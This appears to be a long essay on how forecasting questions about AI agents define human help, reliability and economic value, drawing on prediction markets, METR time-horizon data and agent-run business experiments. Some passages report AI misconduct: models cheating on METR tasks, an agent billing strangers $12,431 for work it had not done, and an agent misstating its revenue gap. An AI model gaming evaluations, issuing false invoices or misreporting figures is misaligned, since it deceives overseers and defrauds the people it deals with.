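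By late 2025, people could make at least small apps without writing code. Casey Newton, a journalist who describes himself as non-technical, told the head of the coding company Replit in a Platformer interview that he had made two Mac apps "by typing into a box". *The State of Vibe-Coding* describes building an interactive tool for dividing up probabilities "without touching the code". It also reports that using Google's Antigravity, which can operate the program it is building and fix its own bugs, reduced the "tedious back and forth". With tools that could not do this, the person had been doing much of the testing.

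Larger products may need more human help. A former executive of the app-building service Bolt.new told Asplund that most users needed technical knowledge, because they had to work with the generated code to get a product into use (*Marketing executive at Bolt.new on AI code editor adoption patterns*). The executive worked there during the company's early growth, so the account may describe weaker tools than today's.

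All of these are personal accounts, and nobody in them counted interventions. But they do show why a finished app reveals so little about how much human help it took, since Newton's apps and an app that a programmer spent weeks correcting could look the same to a user. A project's version history, if the owner publishes it, records who saved each change, which gives some check on the 1% limit. But it cannot show whether a person worked out the change and told the AI what to type. That information is in the conversation with the agent, which most owners have no reason to publish. Work outside the code often leaves no record, so checking the 10% limit depends almost entirely on the owner's word.

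Another comparison case, Manifold's *When will an AI develop, maintain and evolve by itself a full web application*, avoids much of this. For it to resolve, somebody must publish the code and every prompt that produced it. The prompts may not contain code unless the AI wrote it earlier or it is an example request to the application. Anyone must also be able to reuse the prompts and get an application with the same features. This makes it harder to present one lucky attempt as typical, because an outsider can repeat the process. The disadvantage is that a company could have an agent that easily meets the standard but never publish the prompts. The market had only four traders and was still open in May 2026.

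### A checklist for the criteria

These defaults suit a question about whether an agent can do a whole job by itself. A question creator interested in how people and agents work together would allow more human help.

| Human action | Default | What to write into the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Permit | A maximum length for the prompt, and no code in it |
| Supplying tools, accounts and money | Permit | A list made before the start, with nothing added later |
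| Watching the agent | Permit | The observer may stop the agent, but that ends the attempt |
| Approving steps | Permit | Only "yes" is free; a refusal or a suggestion counts as a correction |
| Passing on users' requests | Permit if the job includes serving users | The message may describe what users want, but not how to change the code |
| Reporting, explaining or fixing errors | Forbid | The ban covers plain language as well as code |
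| Writing code | Forbid | Zero lines, which avoids arguments about percentages |
| Choosing among attempts | Forbid | The developer announces each attempt in advance and reports all of them |
| Doing what law or an outside company reserves to people | Permit | Only the reserved act itself; the owner's own preferences do not count |
| Promoting the finished product | Forbid if the job includes finding users | Whether the owner's existing audience counts |

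## Testing whether an agent does a task reliably

Even criteria that ban all human help can leave open how often the agent has to succeed. Suppose an agent builds a good booking app on Monday and a broken one on Tuesday, from the same instructions. It clearly can build the app. To say whether it does so reliably, somebody has to settle four things:

- the success rate, meaning the share of attempts that must succeed
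- the set of tasks from which the attempts come
- the number of attempts needed to measure the rate
- whether anyone may repeat a failed attempt, and how the repeat counts.

Most questions about AI agents specify one of these or none.

### What one success proves

One genuine success is enough to show that an agent "can" do a task. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, AI models have to reproduce existing open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced a program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed hidden tests. The model may have seen the original in training, and Epoch AI cannot rule out that this helped. But models also reproduced several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised. These results are good evidence that AI can write more than 10,000 lines of working code, but much weaker evidence that it does so reliably,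 because models had not solved the whole benchmark.

If an agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all succeed is pⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the success rate is above some threshold, a tester needs a run of successes long enough that an agent exactly at the threshold would achieve it at most 5% of the time. For a threshold of 80%, this takes fourteen successes in a row, because 0.8¹³ is about 5.5% and 0.8¹⁴ is about 4.4%. One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%.

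| Success rate to exceed | Attempts needed with no failures | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

The tester has to choose between the two columns before starting. Deciding to continue to 22 attempts after seeing a failure on the fourteenth gives a weak agent two chances to pass.

These numbers are also valid only if the tester draws the attempts at random from the whole set of tasks, rather than repeating one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fifty-nine attempts at a task from the first group would probably all succeed, although the agent's success rate on the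 whole set was only about half.

### A website from one prompt

Carson Gale's Manifold market *Will an AI be able to create a website via text prompt* was open by March 2023 and had a deadline at the end of 2024. At first, its criteria required only an AI that could use any tools to turn a detailed request and about $100 into a reasonably good-looking website. The market does not use the word "reliably".

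In March 2023, Gale made the criteria more specific by requiring that the AI be generally available to people who could not code, and that the website it built be designed roughly as well as a real one Gale named. In April, Gale limited the user to creating an account and typing text, so the AI had to arrange the hosting itself.

The trader Mitchell Butler then argued that Framer, a website builder with an AI feature, already met the criteria, and posted a site it had made. Another trader noticed that the site had only one page and that its apparent links led nowhere. Butler sold every share at a loss to argue the case without a financial interest, and asked that "gotchas" like this not decide the market.

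Gale was impressed by Framer but rejected it because the design was not close enough to the example, the site lacked interactive elements, and the tool could not take ideas from other websites. Gale conceded that the last requirement may have been too ambitious and offered to relax it if the only obstacle was legal. All three objections were about whether Framer had produced a good enough website even once, so the question of how often it had to do so never came up.

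A trader called Jacy later asked about an AI that made a good personal website for President Biden 90% of the time but always failed at a blog about giraffes for left-handed Swedes. Gale had ChatGPT draft an answer and accepted it. On 30 July 2024, five months before the deadline, Gale added to the criteria an AI-written summary of all the clarifications. Under that summary, the AI needed a high success rate, "e.g., 80-90%", on "a majority of reasonable prompts", and niche prompts were to be used sparingly.

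The addition seems defensible as a clarification, because Gale had written in March 2023 that a user should be able to ask for a site and get one, and a tool that usually failed would not fit that description. But the original text asked whether an AI "can" create a website, which one good website would satisfy, so anyone who had bought Yes shares because of that wording now needed much more to happen.

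The new wording can also be read in two ways. The AI might have to succeed on at least 80% of all reasonable attempts, or it might have to reach an 80% success rate on more than half of the prompts, however badly it does on the others. An AI that succeeded 80% of the time on 51 out of 100 prompts, and never on the other 49, would meet the second standard with an overall success rate of about 41%. Jacy accepted the wording and did not expect the result to be close.

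The market's price on Manifold was 17% on 16 December 2024. The last known price, from slightly later, was 14%. The market's outcome is unknown.

### The "default no" complaint

William Gunn, a trader, wished people would stop creating "default no" questions, in which "every conceivable prompt must work multiple times in a row". Gunn thought traders who read the title would believe they were betting on whether at least one prompt could produce a website, when they were really betting on whether the evidence would force the creator to admit that all reasonable prompts worked repeatedly.

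Gunn exaggerated, because Gale's criteria allowed failures and gave little weight to strange prompts. Another trader, Tulip, replied that the outcome had been uncertain, since the price had been fairly high for a long time and was still 16%. That only partly answers Gunn, because some buyers may have expected Gale to be lenient. The criteria did not list any prompts or name anyone to run them. If nobody runs the test, an AI that would have passed can't be distinguished from one that would have failed.

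Running a test does not necessarily remove the lean towards No. Suppose Gale had required 14 good websites from 14 prompts, the shortest test that can show a success rate above 80% with 95% confidence. An AI whose true success rate was 90% would pass only 23% of the time.

A longer test with a simple pass mark treats Yes and No more evenly. For example, Gale could have collected 100 ordinary requests, given the AI one attempt at each, and resolved Yes if at least 80 of the websites were good enough. An AI with a true success rate of 90% would almost always pass, one at 80% would pass slightly more than half the time, and one at 70% would pass about 2% of the time. Passing would not prove at 95% confidence that the true rate is above 80%, but the criterion would be clear to forecasters.

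A similar market shows that a clear percentage is not enough without such a test. Manifold's *Will AI be able to generate an interactive web front-end* had the same deadline and required "at least 80% success rate". The tasks could be any front-end work that might be expected of a senior engineer, with at least 2,000 non-trivial lines of code. Its creator, Alex Mizrahi, resolved the market to 25% on 6 January 2025 because no benchmark matched the description.

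Mizrahi relied partly on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix reported problems in existing software. OpenAI's o3 had scored about 71% on it, which Mizrahi considered near the 80% threshold but still well below it. But a model's skill at fixing existing software may not match its skill at building a front-end, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. One trader objected that the question was "are we there yet?" and the answer was No. Mizrahi replied that nobody could be certain of that without paying for an evaluation.

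The same trader had asked dozens of people for evidence that AI could already do such work. Only one had shown impressive code, and when the trader tried the same prompts, the result was nothing like it. That person may well have been honest, because when an AI rarely succeeds at a task, somebody who tries often enough will still get a result that others cannot repeat.

### Refactoring at 95%

In Manifold's market *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line*, traders bet on whether, before 2026, an AI system would be able to refactor a codebase of more than 10,000 lines, which means reorganising the code without changing what the program does. The market's opening date is unknown, but the earliest comments mention Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. The market may therefore have opened in 2024, so it is safest to treat it as a comparison case.

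Its criteria come closer than Gale's to defining reliability. They require "very high average reliability (~95%+)" across common programming languages and libraries. The refactored code must be readable and consistent and must not lose any features. The criteria allow one attempt at the final output, so rerunning the same input until the result is valid does not count as a success.

A trader who used GPT-4 every day thought it was right about 80% of the time on an average task, and argued that a system meeting the question's conditions would eliminate 90% of software engineering jobs overnight. Another thought all the conditions were likely to be met before 2025. Neither could point to a test of the number they were both judging. The question's creator wanted to rely on a public benchmark, which "of course doesn't exist yet", and otherwise on the consensus of online forums.

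Testing takes a lot of work, which may be why the creator hoped for a benchmark. Showing a success rate above 95% takes at least 59 refactored codebases without a failure, and somebody has to check each one for lost features. Testing four languages separately to the same standard would take 236 codebases. The word "average" reduces this work, but it allows the system to be much worse at one language than at the others. A system that succeeds every time in Python, Java and C++ but only 80% of the time in C# has an average of exactly 95%.

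The rule on reruns matters as much as the percentage, because a system that succeeds in 63% of single attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in three. The question's creator did not count reruns, so the 95% requirement applied only to first results.

The ban applies only to the user, so the system may test and revise its work internally as many times as it needs. A company could build the three attempts into its product, have the product test each version, and show the user only the best. This seems a fair exception, because the user still gets one result and does not have to recognise a bad one. The system also has a harder job than an unreliable tool whose user picks among its attempts, since it has to identify the good version itself.

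By August 2025, commenters were writing that GPT-5 and Claude Code together could already do the job, but they described a method without reporting how often it worked. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, a case study from August 2026, describes a much more impressive refactoring, in which an agent reworked 189 files in a codebase of 717,000 lines with no human review of the code. The author had considered the change practically impossible to make step by step. The case study is strong evidence of what an agent can do, but it doesn't show how often agents succeed, because it covers a single project and people are less likely to write up the ones that fail.

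The market was at 36% in September 2024, according to Manifold, and 30% in August 2025. Its outcome is unknown.

### Ten thousand lines without a bug

One Metaculus question with "reliably" in its title asks whether, before 2030, AI will reliably write "bug-free" programs longer than 10,000 lines. Metaculus listed the probability at 90% in October 2024. It had reached 95% by November 2025, with 237 forecasters.

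The wording comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who predicted that AI would not be able to do this in 2029. The AI must work from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert user, and gluing together existing libraries does not count. The prediction includes no numerical threshold for "reliably".

In June 2022, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued about the term "bug-free". Several pointed out that people don't consistently write 10,000 lines of code without bugs either. One suggested that, read charitably, the term could mean having no bugs that make the program essentially useless. Others replied that "functional" was also vague, and that a precise definition of "bug-free" might itself run to 10,000 lines. Another reader defended the requirement, arguing that people are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers too, yet nobody excuses a computer for getting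 them wrong.

That defence works for multiplication because anyone can check the answer. Tests can reveal bugs in a program, but a program that passes every test may still have a bug that nobody tested for. A mathematical proof can establish that code matches a formal specification. But Marcus's AI starts from ordinary language, so somebody would still have to decide whether the specification captured what the user meant.

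The length of the program makes perfection much harder. If ten independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. For all ten to succeed 95% of the time, each would need a success rate of about 99.5%. Similarly, if a 10,000-line program consists of 100 sections, each with a 99% chance of being bug-free, the whole program has only a 37% chance of being bug-free.

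This calculation assumes that the agent never fixes its mistakes. Redwood Research found that mistakes on large, easily checked tasks were usually not critical, because the agent could keep testing and repairing its work. An agent with good tests may therefore do much better than the calculation implies. Tests help only with the bugs they detect, so repeated testing makes a "working" program easier to achieve than a "bug-free" one.

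Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* is based on Marcus's prediction, but its creator called "bug-free" "silly" and "untestable" and instead accepts code with no more bugs than a human programmer's version would have. The AI may use libraries as much as programmers normally do. If the AI's version has many small bugs and the human's has a few serious ones, the creator will decide which is better. The market price was 80% in July 2025.

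Comparing the AI with a person is a clear improvement because someone could carry out the comparison. They could give an AI and a programmer the same description, have the same testers examine both programs for the same number of hours, and count the bugs they find. Equal hours matter because testers who spend twice as long on one program will probably find more bugs in it.

The creator also left "reliably" out of the title, and the clarifications do not set a success rate instead. Under them, an agent qualifies if it can handle "typical" projects, such as websites and standard machine-learning work, even if it fails at highly specialised ones. A benchmark that allowed several submissions would also be acceptable. An AI that had fewer bugs than the programmer in six projects out of ten would probably satisfy this market, but it is hard to call that AI reliable. Nobody argued about the word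 "reliably", but its omission could make the two questions resolve differently.

Automatic scoring can also count successes that a human reviewer would reject. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating was so common that METR could not robustly estimate the length of task the model could do half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Criteria that mention only a percentage leave unclear whether cheating counts as success.

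### From 50% to 80%

METR's measurements give an idea of how much the required success rate matters. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve reaches those success rates. Both measure a task's difficulty by human working time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

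METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the time horizon at success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so a model with β = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. With a smaller β, the 80% horizon is an even smaller fraction of the 50% horizon.

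METR's data file, as Metavert read it in October 2026, had these estimates for recent models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 times |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 times |
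| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 times |

The required success rate can change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The estimates are too uncertain to be sure of that ranking, particularly for long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, and explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take people.

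The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons already existed in August 2025, when *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap has persisted as models have improved.

At the 95% success rate in the refactoring market, METR's formula gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about 27 minutes, compared with 17.4 hours at 50%. This estimate is only rough. METR does not publish horizons at 99% because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so a small change in the measured success rate could greatly change a horizon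 in that range.

Reliability also depends on the type of task. METR's tasks in these measurements are mostly self-contained software problems with automatic scoring. For large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research forecast in 2026 a far wider gap than METR measured, with a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of that year but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. On less clear-cut work, models may not have a useful success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and included new tasks. In one of them, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

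For a date question, the choice between 50% and 80% reliability can move the answer by a year. Metavert cites METR's estimate that horizons have been doubling about every 129 days. At that pace, the 80% horizon would take nine to fourteen months to grow fourfold to tenfold, which is the gap between the two columns in the table. A forecaster who predicts the technology perfectly but takes "reliably" to mean half the time would be early by about that much if the resolver requires 80%.

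## Judging whether the work is economically valuable

An agent can do a task reliably without producing anything worth paying for. For example, the long program that Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced was open-source, so anyone could already get it for free. Some forecasting questions therefore ask whether an AI earns money or does somebody's job.

Much of the use of "economically valuable" in AI comes from OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the charter in April 2018, when it was new. In that definition, "economically valuable" describes the work rather than the machine, and limits the comparison to things people get paid to do. An AI that kept accounts better than any accountant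 would meet the standard for accountancy even if nobody ever bought it.

OpenAI has not always used the phrase "economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans" instead, with no economic test. The company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The questions in this section do not use the phrase either. They are about income or a job, so whoever resolves them needs a measure of value, which OpenAI's charter does not provide.

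### Four measures, one agent

There are at least four candidates:

- revenue, or what customers pay
- profit, or what remains after costs
- cost compared with a human worker who does the same job
- replacement, or whether employers use the agent instead of people.

A hypothetical company rents a bookkeeping agent to 200 small firms for $1,000 a month each and spends $260,000 a month on computing and support. A bookkeeper costs each firm $4,000 a month. All 200 firms keep their bookkeepers, who now spend half their time checking the agent's work and the other half on jobs that used to wait.

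| Measure | Monthly figures | Is the agent valuable? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200,000 | Yes |
| Profit | A loss of $60,000 | No |
| Cost against a worker | $3,000 per firm (the fee plus half a bookkeeper's pay), against $4,000 | Yes |
| Replacement | No bookkeeper has lost a job | No |

The third answer would change to No if checking took more than three-quarters of a bookkeeper's time.

A question that uses profit as its measure also needs to define it, because a company can be profitable by one definition and not by another. According to the background of Manifold's *Will we learn that Anthropic lied to investors*, media outlets reported in May 2026 that Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion for one quarter. Manifold's *Will Anthropic become profitable this year?* requires an operating profit in only one month of 2026, and its creator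 accepts some figures that exclude stock-based pay. Manifold's *Will Anthropic be profitable in 2028?* requires a net profit over the whole year, after the cost of training models.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

The best-known business test for an AI agent comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection AI. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) argued that chatbots had more or less passed Alan Turing's test of conversation, and that a new test should measure what an AI can achieve. The AI would be given $100,000 and told to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could still approve "various points", open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman thought something like this could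 be as little as two years away, in July 2025.

Journalists disagreed about how much profit the AI had to make. Fortune (2023) described turning $100,000 into $1 million, which is a profit of $900,000. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* described a profit of $1 million. The instruction could also refer to sales, in which case an agent that bought goods for $950,000 and sold them for $1 million would pass with a profit of only $50,000.

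Hackaday objected that most people would also fail Suleyman's test, and that a simple script for picking mutual funds might do well at it. Restricting the test to retail rules out the script. It is still hard to conclude much from a failure, since a competent shopkeeper might also fail to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a year. Suleyman's later version, quoted in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026), adds the word "legally" but does not mention retail, so it would allow investment again.

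Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* requires the AI to make at least $1 million in net income, not just in sales, starting from at most $100,000. The criteria set the title's "a few months" at 12 months. The AI may hire people but must make the final decisions. For example, it can employ a designer as long as the AI itself decides whether the design is good enough. Its owners may do anything that only humans can legally do. A credible article, research paper or company blog post had to describe the success by August 2026, so a system that needed all 12 months would have had to start by about August 2025.

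The market's price was 15% in April 2025. Manifold's *Markets by Metastable*, a list of the creator's markets, listed it as still open at 15% in June 2026, with 12 traders. Its outcome is unknown, but a No resolution is by far the most likely because none of the experiments described below came close to the target.

Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million…”* is a comparison case that opened on 26 April 2024. Its title repeats Suleyman's instruction in full and sets a deadline of 1 January 2030. The forecast was 17.8% in mid-2025, based on 58 forecasters, and 13% in November 2025, based on 64.

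The Metaculus question allowed more than three extra years, so if it described the same event as the Manifold question, its probability should have been clearly higher. In November 2025 it was instead slightly below Manifold's usual 15%. Metaculus forecasters may have expected a stricter reading of the instruction, but more probably the Manifold price was stale. That market had a dozen traders using play money, so nobody had much to gain by pushing the price from 15% down to 2%.

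### Agents that ran real businesses

Companies began to test something like Suleyman's idea in 2025, on a much smaller scale. Anthropic had a practical reason to try it, since models are of limited economic use if they cannot work for days or weeks without human intervention. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Among other mistakes, the agent let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

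Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. The agent ran on newer models and could see what it had paid for each item. Its makers also required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, one of the changes that helped most. A second agent acted as chief executive and cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. People still stocked the shelves, checked purchases before the agent could make them, and got it out of bad deals.

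Five traders bet on whether Anthropic would report a "net profit" for a later phase before 2026. The market has resolved, but its outcome is unknown. Anthropic describes an improving trend without stating a total, so the market's creator may have had to work out the answer from a chart.

In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent arranged permits, suppliers and staff, and people made the coffee. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) reported that the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, and described the agent as driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS (2026) covered the same café under the headline *Andon Labs Handed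 an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained the losses. This matters for a question about net income, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. Suppose the café spent $16,000 in its first month, of which $12,000 bought ovens and furniture that will last five years. Only $200 of that $12,000 would count as an expense in the first month. The café would then report a profit of $1,500 for a month in which it paid out $10,300 more than it took in.

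Andon Labs also opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent named Luna, which had $100,000 to spend, the same amount as in Suleyman's test. According to *World's first AI store manager*, Luna signed a lease, negotiated with suppliers and hired staff. By September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) had relayed a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

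Two other experiments gave agents more freedom. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). In 72 hours the models earned nothing, and most chose to sleep for more than half of that time. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs started 15 online businesses, five for each of three leading models. Each business had $1,000 and no human help (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026). The agents could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to sell something that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

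All 15 lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* also show revenue and profit pointing in opposite directions:

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. But 77 hours is a very short time for a new shop to find customers, so the losses are weak evidence about what these models could do in a year. Models do make money over a simulated year of running a vending machine in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500.

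None of the real experiments would have met the Manifold criteria, and most failed on more than the amount of money:

| Experiment | On a retail web platform? | AI as final decision-maker? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, second phase | No, vending machines in offices | Partly, since people checked purchases | Few loss-making weeks |
| Stockholm café | No | Mostly | $5,700 in sales, over $16,000 spent |
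| San Francisco shop | No | Mostly | Losing money |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven agents | Unclear | Yes | No revenue |
| Andon Labs' 15 businesses | Yes, if a shop's own website counts as a platform | Yes | Losses of $18 to $503 |

### If somebody reported a million

If a company announced that its agent had made $1 million, whoever resolved the question would still have to decide whether the agent was responsible for the earnings.

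Luna's first dismissal of a worker is a small example of the difficulty. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and acted only after a reminder. Luna made the final decision, which satisfies the Manifold clause, but whoever gave the reminder chose the subject and the timing. A year of well-timed reminders could account for much of a shop's profit without a person making any final decision, and only the vaguer phrase "minimal human intervention" would rule that out.

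Question writers can more easily rule out success by luck. Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, a comparison case, stood at 11% in December 2025 and limited the AI's starting money to $100. A trader asked about 100 AIs placing sports bets until one of them won $10,000. If each has a fair 1% chance of turning $100 into $10,000, at least one will succeed 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), although the group only breaks even on average. The creator had excluded any activity in which someone could deploy many agents and have one succeed by chance. The million-dollar market has no such clause. Its restriction to retail excludes betting, but a company could open a thousand shops and write about the one whose product went viral. Counting the combined profit of all the shops would prevent this.

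An owner's existing audience can help a shop as much as it can help an app, and a limit on starting cash does not restrict this advantage. The agents in Project Vend sold to people who worked in the building and enjoyed the experiment. But a modest head start may not help much. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over a phone app that already had 61 users. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and had made no new revenue.

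The remaining evidence is the accounts, which are usually private. The Manifold criteria accept a company's blog post, but a company could easily base one on the agent's own figures, which need checking. For example, in a message that Anthropic published, the chief-executive agent gave a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, when the gap was actually $12,350.80.

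Invoices don't prove that an agent did valuable work either. One of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers cancelled the bills. If everyone had paid, the agent would have passed the forecasting market's $10,000 threshold in three days. The market's creator had ruled out theft by requiring a "voluntary transaction", but people pay false invoices willingly, so requiring an "honest" transaction would have been safer.

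The question writer also has to decide whether net income includes the cost of running the model. The seven agents used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each, more than the $300 each had to trade with. If the criteria leave out this cost, a business could count as profitable only because the developer pays for its computing.

### The entry-level coder

The other way to define value is by whether an AI can do a particular job. The Manifold market *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* required an AI to take coding tasks described in ordinary language and do every step of the work of a programmer "just out of undergrad", from copying and editing the code to writing tests, submitting the changes and discussing them with managers. When the market resolved No on 6 January 2026, its creator, vluzko, said that traders had had almost four years to ask questions. The market therefore seems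 to have opened in 2022, which would make it an early question and not just a comparison case.

The criteria list the steps of the job but hardly describe how well the AI must do them. One trader pointed out early on that somebody could probably build a system that did the whole job badly. Asked how good the AI had to be, vluzko answered, "As well as an entry-level coder", and added that the simplest way to a Yes resolution was for technology companies to start using AI for such work. When resolving the market, vluzko gave a more personal reason, saying that the outcome felt "incredibly close" but that it wasn't useful to them to give Claude Code a junior developer's load of work and simply review the result. In the argument that followed, the standard became whether one would be indifferent between an AI and a new hire.

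| Standard | Where it came from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the coding loop | Written criteria | Ability |
| As good as an entry-level coder | Reply to a trader | Quality of work |
| Companies use AI for the work | The same reply, as the easiest evidence | Replacement |
| Useful to vluzko | Comment on resolving | One person's experience |

An AI could meet some of these standards and not others. Another trader thought companies might accept somewhat worse work from an AI because it would be so much cheaper, which would satisfy the third standard but not the second. Another said that some junior jobs had already disappeared because a senior developer with an agent could do the extra work, which is replacement without any AI going through the loop by itself.

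The trader AdamK objected that the criteria did not mention usefulness to vluzko, and that anyone who planned to resolve on that basis should have said so earlier. AdamK also argued that "just out of undergrad" is not a demanding standard. vluzko replied that traders had years to ask for clarification or to demand a Yes when coding agents took off, and that no discussion was needed when the resolution agreed with the market price. AdamK answered that traders should not have to ask a creator to apply the criteria.

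AdamK's argument is stronger. Silence from traders cannot add a condition to a question. The price is not independent support either, because Manifold traders are partly predicting what the creator will do. But a No was still defensible on the second standard, which follows naturally from the title and which vluzko had stated in public. The trader Isaac King had spent over $200 trying to get Claude to complete a project that King thought any hireable junior developer could do easily, and it had failed. Someone responded by asking how many 2019 graduates would have completed the same project in 80 hours, and guessed at most 80%, though nobody had tested this.

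A clarification from March 2025 had made matters worse. vluzko had told a trader that existing AIs could not already replace entry-level coders. Manifold's automatic summary turned this into a rule that excluded models "available at the time of resolution", which, taken literally, made a Yes resolution impossible.

In Manifold's *AI for AI 1*, a 2024 market about "intern-level" machine-learning engineering, vluzko set aside one month to revise the criteria in response to feedback. This is sensible because traders who ask how good the AI must be get an answer before most of the betting.

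### More code, but not more use

If a question were resolved by counting what programmers produce with AI, instead of by such judgements, the answer would depend heavily on what was counted. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

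Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. For example, if code (C) and human effort (H) have equal weight and both start at 1, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

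Even the releases may have little economic value. The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them, and a larger share failed to find even a modest audience. The data don't show whether the apps are poor or users need more time to discover them. Either way, a question that counted only code could resolve Yes years before one that also required users, as the market on Ngo's app prediction does.

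This evidence is of limited use for judging autonomous agents, because the 30% comes from autocomplete and from agents that work alongside a developer. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which by design cannot release software directly. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so an AI could do much of an entry-level coder's work at a bank without adding an app to any of the four marketplaces.

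## Finding evidence when nobody has run the test

A shop's accounts or a coding agent's log can settle a question only if somebody has run the agent. Many forecasting questions describe a test that nobody has run, so the resolver must decide whether a system that would probably pass is enough for a Yes.

Questions use three standards, often without distinguishing them:

- a system could do the task
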